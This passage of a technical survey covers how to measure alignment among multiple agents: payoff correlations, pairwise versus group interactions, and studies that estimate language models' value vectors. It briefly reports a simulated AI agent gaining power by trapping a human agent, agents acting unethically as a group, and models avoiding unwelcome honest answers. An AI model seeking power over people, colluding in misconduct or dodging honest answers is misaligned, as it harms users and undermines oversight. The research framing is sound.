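The left side is the total the players get. The middle is the highest total that any outcome gives, and the right side is what they would get if each could have its own favourite outcome. The first gap is a loss from poor coordination. The second comes from conflict between the objectives, and its negative is Stavrianos and Turner's measure of alignment. (Divided by the number of agents, the second gap is the shortfall from ideal welfare that Sourbut and colleagues bound using collective alignment.)

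The table compares these measures for four games at their equilibria:

| Game | Payoff correlation | Kosoy's score, B with A and A with B | Loss from conflict | Loss from coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | −0.69 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two self-driving cars | 0.15 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.99 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 196 |
| Shared server | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

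The Traveller's Dilemma has the highest correlation, but each agent makes the worst possible choice for the other. If A claims 2 euros, A gets 4 when B claims more and 2 when B also claims 2. Almost all of the loss in this game comes from coordination, so making the objectives more alike would barely reduce that loss unless the agents also changed how they act.

The two losses depend on the units of utility. They can also depend heavily on outcomes that nobody expects, as Stavrianos and Turner acknowledge. If a far-fetched outcome gave one player a payoff of a million and badly hurt the other, the loss from conflict could be enormous even if neither player would ever bring that outcome about.

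Mannion and Rădulescu, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, examined how the similarity of two players' preferences relates to their equilibria. Both players in their game receive the same two payoffs, such as (3, 1) or (1, 2), but may value them differently. When each player's utility was a weighted sum of the two payoffs, every combination of weights they tried had at least one Pareto optimal equilibrium, meaning that no joint strategy gives more of one payoff without giving less of the other. When each utility was instead the product of the two payoffs, each raised to the power of its weight, some combinations had only equilibria that were not Pareto optimal. They searched a grid of strategies, so they may have missed equilibria between its points.

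Mannion and Rădulescu call their measure of similarity a correlation, but it is the coefficient of determination, which divides the squared differences between the two utilities by the variance of only one of them. When utilities are weighted sums of the payoffs, a player who values only one payoff and a player who values both equally score either 0.5 or 0, depending on whose variance is used. Two players who each value a different payoff score −1, which Mannion and Rădulescu describe as a perfect negative correlation. But they calculated this score over a grid where the two payoffs vary independently, so the ordinary correlation there is 0. The ordinary correlation over the game's four outcomes is −0.82.

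### Unrelated goals in a shared world

Agents with unrelated final goals may still want to control the same things. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested this in a simulated maze with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The maze has 31 open cells, which makes 961 possible pairs of positions. Each agent gets a random reward for each pair, independent of the other agent's reward.

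The human agent first learns the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze that policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many random goals. An agent's power in a situation is the future reward it can expect from there, averaged over all these goals, so it measures how useful the situation is for goals in general.

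Across the 961 situations, the two agents' powers had a correlation of −0.54 when both planned only a short way ahead and −0.32 when they planned far ahead. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation was about −0.5. On that grid, the agents' powers stayed negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

A small calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the human agent has two moves, and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the AI agent can't move, the human agent chooses the better of two rewards and expects a reward of about 0.67. If the AI agent also has two moves, the human agent can't predict which it will make, so each of the human agent's moves could lead to either of two rewards, and its expected reward falls to 0.62. The AI agent knows the human agent's policy, so having a second move available raises its expected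 reward from 0.50 to 0.67. Giving the AI agent more options therefore increases its power and reduces the human agent's.

This explanation assumes that each agent's reward depends on the other agent's position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and neither could block the other, each agent's power would also depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 situations would be exactly zero. The human agent also can't adapt once the AI agent starts to pursue its own goals. So the experiment shows that independent goals can lead to conflict over power in a shared world, but the size of the effect depends on these assumptions.

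In a second version, the two agents couldn't occupy the same cell. Harris and simonsdsuo found that the correlation was then −0.45 for both planning horizons. Agents that plan only a short way ahead were in less conflict than before, because both lose options when they are adjacent and so benefit from staying apart, while agents that plan far ahead were in more conflict. The AI agent had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this tactic appeared fairly abruptly when the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

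### When the effects of many agents add up

Suppose every agent in a group takes a small step of the same length t along its own unit vector, without consulting the others. If the effects of these steps simply add up, agent i's gain is, to first order,

$$t\,\lVert g_i\rVert\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(g_i,g_j)\Bigr)$$

This is the same sum as in the proof that strong pairwise agreement guarantees a common improvement direction. If no cosine is negative, every agent gains, even without working out a shared direction. The steps can differ in length, because each agent gains from its own step and no other agent's step harms it.

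If some cosines are negative, an agent can lose, as an agent at 150° to two identical ones would. But the agents can't all lose, because their bracketed terms add up to the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors, which is never negative. The same holds for steps of different lengths if each agent's term is weighted by the length of its step.

Both agents lose in the prisoner's dilemma because each controls only its own action. Suppose defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If the first coordinate is how much agent 1 defects and the second is how much agent 2 defects, the agents' gradients are (1, −2) and (−2, 1). If each agent could move along its whole gradient, their steps would add up to (−1, −1), which means less defection by both, and each would gain 1. But agent 1 controls only the first coordinate and agent 2 only the second, so their combined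 step is (1, 1), and each loses 1.

A high cosine doesn't protect agents whose control is limited in this way. Add a third feature that both agents value at 5 but neither can affect, and the gradients become (1, −2, 5) and (−2, 1, 5). Their cosine is now 0.7, yet the agents still defect and still lose 1 each. The relevant comparison is between one agent's gradient and the step that another agent will actually take. If dⱼ is agent j's step, then agent i's gain is

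$$\sum_j g_i\cdot d_j$$

If no term in this sum is negative for any agent, no agent is worse off. Checking this for 20 agents takes 380 comparisons between different agents, two for each pair, because A may harm B without B harming A. One also has to check that no agent's step harms the agent itself.

A group of agents can be worse off when all of them act, even if every pair is better off when both act. Suppose acting raises an agent's own utility by 1 and lowers every other agent's by 0.1. If two agents act, each gets 0.9, so every pair looks safe. But if 12 agents act, each gets 1 − 11 × 0.1 = −0.1, and if 20 act, each gets −0.9. Pairwise tests can detect this problem if they measure each agent's effect on the other separately, so that the effects can be added up across the group.

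### When the effects interact

Large combined steps can cause harm even when all the agents want exactly the same thing. Suppose several assistants control the heating in a room that is at 18 degrees, and all want it at 20. Each assistant that acts raises the temperature by 1 degree. If one acts, the room gets closer to 20 degrees, and if two act, it reaches 20. If five act, it reaches 23, which is worse than if none had acted. Every cosine is 1, but the benefit of one assistant's action depends on how many others act.

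Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that alignment among several agents depends heavily on their interaction and social environment, and should be treated as a dynamic process. Anthropic reports that agents trained individually to be aligned can act in misaligned ways as a group, for example by completing unethical or illegal tasks. A very simple game can show how tests of individual agents and pairs miss such a problem.

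Three agents share a server that can handle two jobs. Each agent gains 1 by running its job, but if all three run, the server fails and each agent loses 5. With xᵢ equal to 1 if agent i runs its job and 0 otherwise,

$$u_i=x_i-5\,x_1x_2x_3$$

Any one or two of the agents can run their jobs safely, but if all three run them, each gets −4. The three jobs form a minimal conflicting set, though here the conflict can occur without any agent being unreasonable or hostile.

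If exactly two agents run their jobs, the game is in equilibrium, because either of them would lose 1 by stopping and the third would get −4 by starting. There are three such equilibria, one for each agent that might be left out. The agents can't tell which one to follow without some way to coordinate.

There is also an equilibrium in which every agent runs its job with the same probability p. An agent that runs its job gains 1 and loses 5 if both others run theirs, so it is indifferent when

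$$1-5p^2=0,\qquad p=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx0.447$$

The server then fails with a probability of p³, or about 9%. Each agent's expected payoff is 0, the same as if nobody ever ran a job. (In three further equilibria, one agent always runs its job and the other two each run theirs 20% of the time, with a 4% chance of failure.)

The correlation between the agents' payoffs, the usual measure of alignment, does not show whether the server will fail. Over all eight possible outcomes, weighted equally, the correlation between any two agents' payoffs is 0.89, so their objectives look well aligned. The correlation is high because a server failure gives every agent a very low payoff. If testers never run all three jobs together, they see only the other seven outcomes, and the correlation over these is −0.17.

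The additive result still holds for small steps in this game. Suppose every agent raises its probability from 0 to p. An agent's own gain is proportional to p, while its expected loss from a failure is 5p³, which is far smaller when p is near 0. Each agent's payoff peaks at 0.17, when p is about 0.26. Beyond that, each agent still gains by raising its own probability, but they all lose when everyone does so, and by p = 0.447 they have lost the whole benefit.

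### Isolating the three-way effect

We can separate the effects of single agents, pairs and larger groups by comparing what happens when different sets of agents act. Let v(S) be one agent's utility when the agents in S run their jobs and the others don't. The interaction between agents 1 and 2 is

$$v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\varnothing)$$

This is the part of their joint effect that is left after subtracting their separate effects. In the overload game, it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for agent 1's utility. The three-way interaction is

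$$v(123)-v(12)-v(13)-v(23)+v(1)+v(2)+v(3)-v(\varnothing)$$

For agent 1, this is −4 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −5, the loss from a server failure. The same pattern of alternating signs gives the interaction for any larger group. Adding v(∅), the separate effects, and the interactions of all the subsets of S gives v(S).

The three-way term appears only in v(123). Changing it from −5 to −5,000 or +5 changes no result for one or two agents. So no number of pairwise tests, however accurate, can put a limit on it without some further assumption. With 20 agents, there is such a term for every group of three and also for every larger group:

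| What to test | Number of combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs | 190 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 |
| All subsets, including the empty set | 1,048,576 |

At one test a minute, testing the pairs would take just over three hours, and testing the full set of groups would take about two years. This assumes that each agent can only act or not act. With more options, each group requires several tests.

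### Structure that makes fewer tests enough

If effects are additive, the result for every subset can be calculated from one test in which no agent acts and one test of each agent acting alone. For 20 agents, that takes 21 tests. It takes 211 if there are also pairwise interactions, and 1,351 if there are three-way interactions as well. The heating example has pairwise interactions but no larger ones if each assistant's loss is the squared distance from 20 degrees. The loss is 4 when no assistant acts, falls by 3 for each assistant that acts, and rises by 2 for each pair that acts. For five assistants, this gives 4 − 15 + 20 = 9, the correct loss at 23 degrees.

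Predictions for a large group can still be inaccurate, because small errors in the tests add up. With only pairwise interactions among 20 agents, the predicted result for the full group is

$$\sum_{i<j}v(ij)-18\sum_i v(i)+171\,v(\varnothing)$$

If every test has an independent error of about 0.01, the prediction has an error of about 1.9. A very accurate measurement of the case where no agent acts would reduce this to about 0.8.

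Pairwise effects don't guarantee that the agents can reach a good outcome, either. For example, the three radio transmitters interfere with one another only in pairs, but because there are only two channels, two of them have to share one.

Other kinds of structure can help more than a limit on the size of interactions. Suppose 20 agents share a server that fails whenever three or more jobs run, at a cost of 5 to everyone. The interaction terms for this simple rule are −5 for every group of three, +15 for every group of four and −30 for every group of five, and the signs keep alternating for larger groups. But if only the number of jobs is known to matter, 21 tests cover every case. If instead an extra job is known never to prevent a failure, one successful test with all 20 jobs would show that every smaller group is safe. And if each job uses a fixed amount of memory, and the server fails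 only when it runs out, one can measure the 20 amounts and add them up.

These assumptions need separate evidence, because testing pairs won't show whether three-way effects are zero. That evidence has to come from knowing how the server works or from testing some larger groups. Testing a random sample of groups can reveal common interactions but may miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of agents.

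### What communication can repair

In the overload game, communication can solve most of the problem. If a scheduler picks two agents at random each time and tells them to run their jobs, each agent's expected payoff is 2/3, compared with 0 when each independently runs its job with probability 0.447. The agents don't need a binding agreement, because an agent told to run its job gains 1 by doing so, and the agent told to wait would get −4 by disobeying.

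The agents don't need to send messages if they act in turn and can see what the others have done. The first two run their jobs and the third waits. But if all three respond to the previous round at the same moment, they can alternate between failure and idleness, with an average of −2 per round. After a round in which nobody ran a job, each one starts its job, and the server fails. After the failure, each one sees that the other two ran their jobs, so it waits.

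The agents' expected payoffs also depend on what they do when a message is lost. Suppose each message is lost 10% of the time. If agents run their jobs unless told to wait, the server fails 10% of the time and each agent's expected payoff is 0.2. If they wait unless told to run, a lost message only wastes a place on the server, and each agent's expected payoff is 0.6.

Messages alone don't help when an agent would gain by breaking its promise. Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can both promise to cooperate, but each still does better by defecting. The self-driving cars have the same problem if they toss a coin for the autobahn, because the loser would gain 1 by joining the other car there. A binding agreement would solve this, and so would an enforceable payment from the car on the autobahn to the one on the beachfront. If the payment is in the same units as the utilities, any amount between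 1 and 3 leaves both cars at least as well off as in the jam and removes the beachfront car's reason to switch.

Communication can also help some agents but leave another worse off. Two of the three agents in the overload game could agree to run their jobs every time, leaving the third with nothing. Running its own job would only lower the third agent's payoff to −4. A scheduler that rotates turns avoids this and makes testing easier. If it never lets more than two of 20 agents run at once, and the idle agents have no effect, testers need to check only the 20 single agents and 190 pairs.

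## Measuring the objectives of real AI systems

Language models have no written utility function, so researchers have to estimate two models' objectives before comparing them, usually by asking each model to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. They can then calculate the cosine between the estimated objectives, but the estimates contain errors, and a small error in one cosine can change the answer for a whole group.

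### From choices to a value vector

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, since a model's answers vary at random, and swapped the order of the options.

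A random-utility model then turns the answers into numbers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², with a new draw for each question. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 apart and both outcomes have a σ of 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model picks the better outcome about 92% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that fit the observed choices best, and the list of means is the value vector. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so the procedure concentrates on pairs with similar estimated utilities and on outcomes that it has seldom compared.

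The scale of these utilities comes from how consistently the model chooses, not from preferences over lotteries. These can differ, since someone who always takes $10 over $9 has a consistent preference but not a strong one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about lotteries, and compared each lottery's estimated utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

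A fitted vector means little if the choices behind it are inconsistent. One check is to look for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Another check is to predict choices that weren't used in the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of these choices correctly.

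### Do models' values converge?

Mazeika and colleagues estimated vectors for 23 models and calculated the cosine for every pair. They show the cosines in a grid, with the models ordered by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The more capable two models are, the more similar their utilities, though the text doesn't give individual values. Utilities also vary less among models with similar scores as those scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from overlapping training data. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) attributes a similar narrowing across versions of the Qwen models to larger scale combined with repeated alignment training.

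Random error could also produce part of this trend. Let r_A be the correlation between two independent estimates of agent A's vector, and r_B the same for agent B. If the errors are unrelated, the measured correlation between the agents is about √(r_A r_B) times the true one. Suppose every pair of models had a true correlation of 0.8. If repeated estimates correlated at 0.5 for weak models and 0.95 for strong ones, the measured correlation would be about 0.4 between two weak models and 0.76 between two strong ones. The strong models would look more alike only because their estimates were more reliable.

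Any such correlation also depends on which outcomes are listed. This list includes an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which most agents would presumably rank low. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate American politicians, the correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13, the lowest of any pair, between Sanders and Donald Trump. Even political opponents therefore had a positive correlation in this test.

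Two studies compare newer models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. Each situation came with four actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence, and a model's vector records how often it chose each of ten values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two questions to answer, or between two work assignments, and then start on the one they chose.

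| What the models chose | Entries in each vector | Correlation between models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice (Huang and colleagues) | 10 values | 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair |
| Questions (Wang and colleagues) | 10 types of question | Median 0.79 |
| Questions (Wang and colleagues) | 200 questions | Median 0.63 |
| Assignments (Wang and colleagues) | 9 industries | Median 0.53 |
| Assignments (Wang and colleagues) | 180 assignments | Median 0.46 |

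Wang and colleagues used rank correlations, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the first row. Some pairs of models had correlations near or slightly below zero on the work assignments. Models tended to resemble others of similar strength. Random error alone wouldn't explain this, because it would make two weak models look the least alike.

Part of the difference between the rows comes from averaging. A model's vector in the first row summarises its answers to 15,000 questions (a tenth as many for one slower model), and two models can choose each value equally often while giving different advice in many situations. Averaging also affects Huang and colleagues' comparison with people, whose correlations with one another ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Each person answered only about 107 questions. If a person chooses a value 10% of the time, that share has a sampling error of about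 3 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model, so some of the variation among people is noise. When Huang and colleagues averaged the answers of 47 people, that average correlated at 0.99 with the models' average.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also reports evidence that models have similar values, though only from forced choices by a limited set of models. Models can also agree on something that people don't want. All 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even though that answer might help the person asking.

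### Order and indifference

A forced choice between two options doesn't let a model report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models, when they had no clear preference, always chose A or always chose B, even after the options swapped places. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted other choices much better.

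But a model with a mild preference for x and a strong habit of answering A would also answer A in both orders, and the average would record it as indifferent. Wang and colleagues estimate that position alone gave Llama 3.3 70B odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first work assignment listed. They correct for position when they estimate preferences but still count any resulting cycles as incoherence. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases on average. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the cases, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out.

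Slightly improving one option can help distinguish indifference from a hidden preference, because a truly indifferent agent should then choose the improved option. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a related test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, made three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements. Against the same statement, a coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed for all seven versions.

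| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that reasoning helps more than size. They acknowledge that the test is strict, because a single small dip in the series counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 58.6% would correspond to about one dip in every 12 steps. That is much less alarming than a 41% failure rate sounds, but it is still a problem for anyone who needs exact utilities.

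They also find no clear rise in coherence with capability, which seems to contradict both Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, though the tests differ. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and found fewer in the more capable ones (a correlation of −0.67 for questions). Without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for work assignments, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles is fairly good for simple questions and weak for longer tasks.

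### Wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. None of the changes gave the model another task to do while choosing.

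In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the choices five models made when asked the bare question with those they made while planning a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Over 50 outcomes, the order of the broad categories mostly held, but rankings within a category changed substantially. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

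Exchange rates can change this much even if the value vectors stay similar. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N units of a good with the curve a ln N + b. If two goods have the same a, the number of units of the second good worth one unit of the first is

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

Raising b₁ by 0.9a therefore multiplies the rate by about 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of that size would change the ten to about four or 25, depending on its direction. To predict how two models will divide resources, one should therefore measure their values in the context where they will work rather than rely on a high cosine from another context.

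### Preferences and actions

A model's choices between descriptions may not match what it does. Huang and colleagues gave their models a standard values questionnaire as well as the advice questions, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. *Alignment Revisited* similarly compares general principles with decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios are hypothetical too, so they made their own models start the task the models chose.

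Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as if for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was tied to preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

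The models could have done better work, because entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of their comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, so the models didn't simply ignore the stated consequences. But the fitted utilities didn't predict the quality of the work. Mazeika and colleagues found, however, that in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, their largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities thus seem to predict which option a model will name better than how well it will work towards that option, and both matter for agents that act separately.

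### From pairs to groups

Most of these comparisons are between two models. The random games of Sourbut and colleagues and the simulations of Kierans and colleagues cover larger groups, but the researchers generated or assigned the agents' objectives.

A 2025 workshop paper, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, comes closer. In its experiments, subsets of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and decided who was to blame. GPT changed its verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. The models reached consensus much more often when they spoke in turn than when they answered simultaneously, because the order of speaking had a strong effect. Consensus is not good evidence of similar values, since it may only mean that the more flexible models gave way.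 The main findings concern how models revise their verdicts, not whether agreement within each pair predicts agreement among all three.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resolve conflicts by negotiating with a copy of itself. The two copies had opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and up to seven turns to agree on a plan. Training substantially improved how the model handled conflicts. The experiment used only two agents, partly to make each dialogue easier to trace, so it can't show how adding a third role would affect the negotiation.

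Neither experiment shows whether pairwise scores predict conflict in a group. A direct test would measure each model's values first, then give the same decisions to every pair and every group of three, in a random speaking order. It would need some decisions like the choice of meeting slots, where every pair has an acceptable option but the group doesn't. Without them, pairwise scores could appear to predict group conflict only because the test left out the hard cases.

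High cosines between real models wouldn't make such a test unnecessary. Suppose three models agree completely about how broad categories of outcome compare, which accounts for 80% of the variance in each model's utilities. The other 20% comes from disputes within one category, say housing policy, where their vectors are 120° apart. Every pair then has an overall correlation of

$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-0.5)=0.7$$

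Making an asteroid impact less likely would help all three, but if they are deciding only on housing policy, no change they could make would help all three.

### When an estimation error changes the verdict

Suppose three agents' objectives depend on two features, and their estimated vectors point at 0°, 90° and 175°. A step at 87.5° helps all three, though its cosine with the first and third vectors is only 0.04. If the third vector really points at 185°, no direction helps all three. The 10° error changes the cosine between the second and third vectors from 0.09 to −0.09 and leaves the other two pairwise cosines unchanged.

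Errors can also make a group appear to have a common improvement direction when it has none. Suppose three agents divide a fixed total, so that every cosine is −0.5, exactly at the threshold of −1/(m − 1). If their vectors have hundreds of entries with independent errors, and repeated estimates of the same vector correlate at 0.95, the measured cosines will be about −0.475. The group will then appear to have a shared direction with a margin of about 0.13. This direction comes entirely from the errors, and the agents' true gains along it still add up to zero. This will happen nearly every time, because random errors in a long list almost always make three vectors linearly independent. A sensible precaution is to find the direction with half of the data and check it against the other half.

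The choice of outcomes is another source of error. If 500 outcomes are a random sample of those that matter, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.045. With nine entries, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison by industry, the standard error is about 0.35, so the correlation for any one pair of models poorly predicts how they would compare on other industries.

Large groups require much more precise estimates. Suppose all 435 pairs among 30 agents have a true correlation of 0.05, so the group has strong pairwise agreement. With 500 outcomes, about 57 of the pairs would appear to have a negative correlation, and the group would fail the test. For 101 agents, the threshold is −0.01, and reducing the standard error to half that size, 0.005, would take about 40,000 outcomes. In such cases, it is better to repeat the estimate with different samples of choices and outcomes and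 report how often the verdict changes than to give a single yes or no.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents can sometimes settle their differences by talking, but the communication they need can grow quickly with the size of the group. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, human or artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives each possible state of a task a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one, and they exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. All the agents use the same scoring functions, so the study covers disagreements that come from beliefs and information, but not the further problem of agents wanting different things.

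Nayebi proves that some cases require at least a constant times

$$M\,N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, however intelligent the agents are. Twice as many objectives double this minimum, and going from 3 agents to 30 multiplies it by 100. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems. The bound describes the worst case, however, so a particular group that starts out close to agreement may need far less.

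He also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, after a number of messages of at most a constant times

$$M N^2 D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where D is the largest number of possible states in any task. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. The second term is so sensitive to N partly because agreement between pairs has to be much more reliable in a larger group. If each pair has a small chance of failing to agree, the chance that at least one pair fails can be as high as the sum over all pairs. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so a 1% chance for each pair guarantees nothing about the group. To keep the group's chance of failure on one objective below 1%, Nayebi's proof requires each pair to fail at most 1%/N² of the time, which is 0.0025% for 20 agents.
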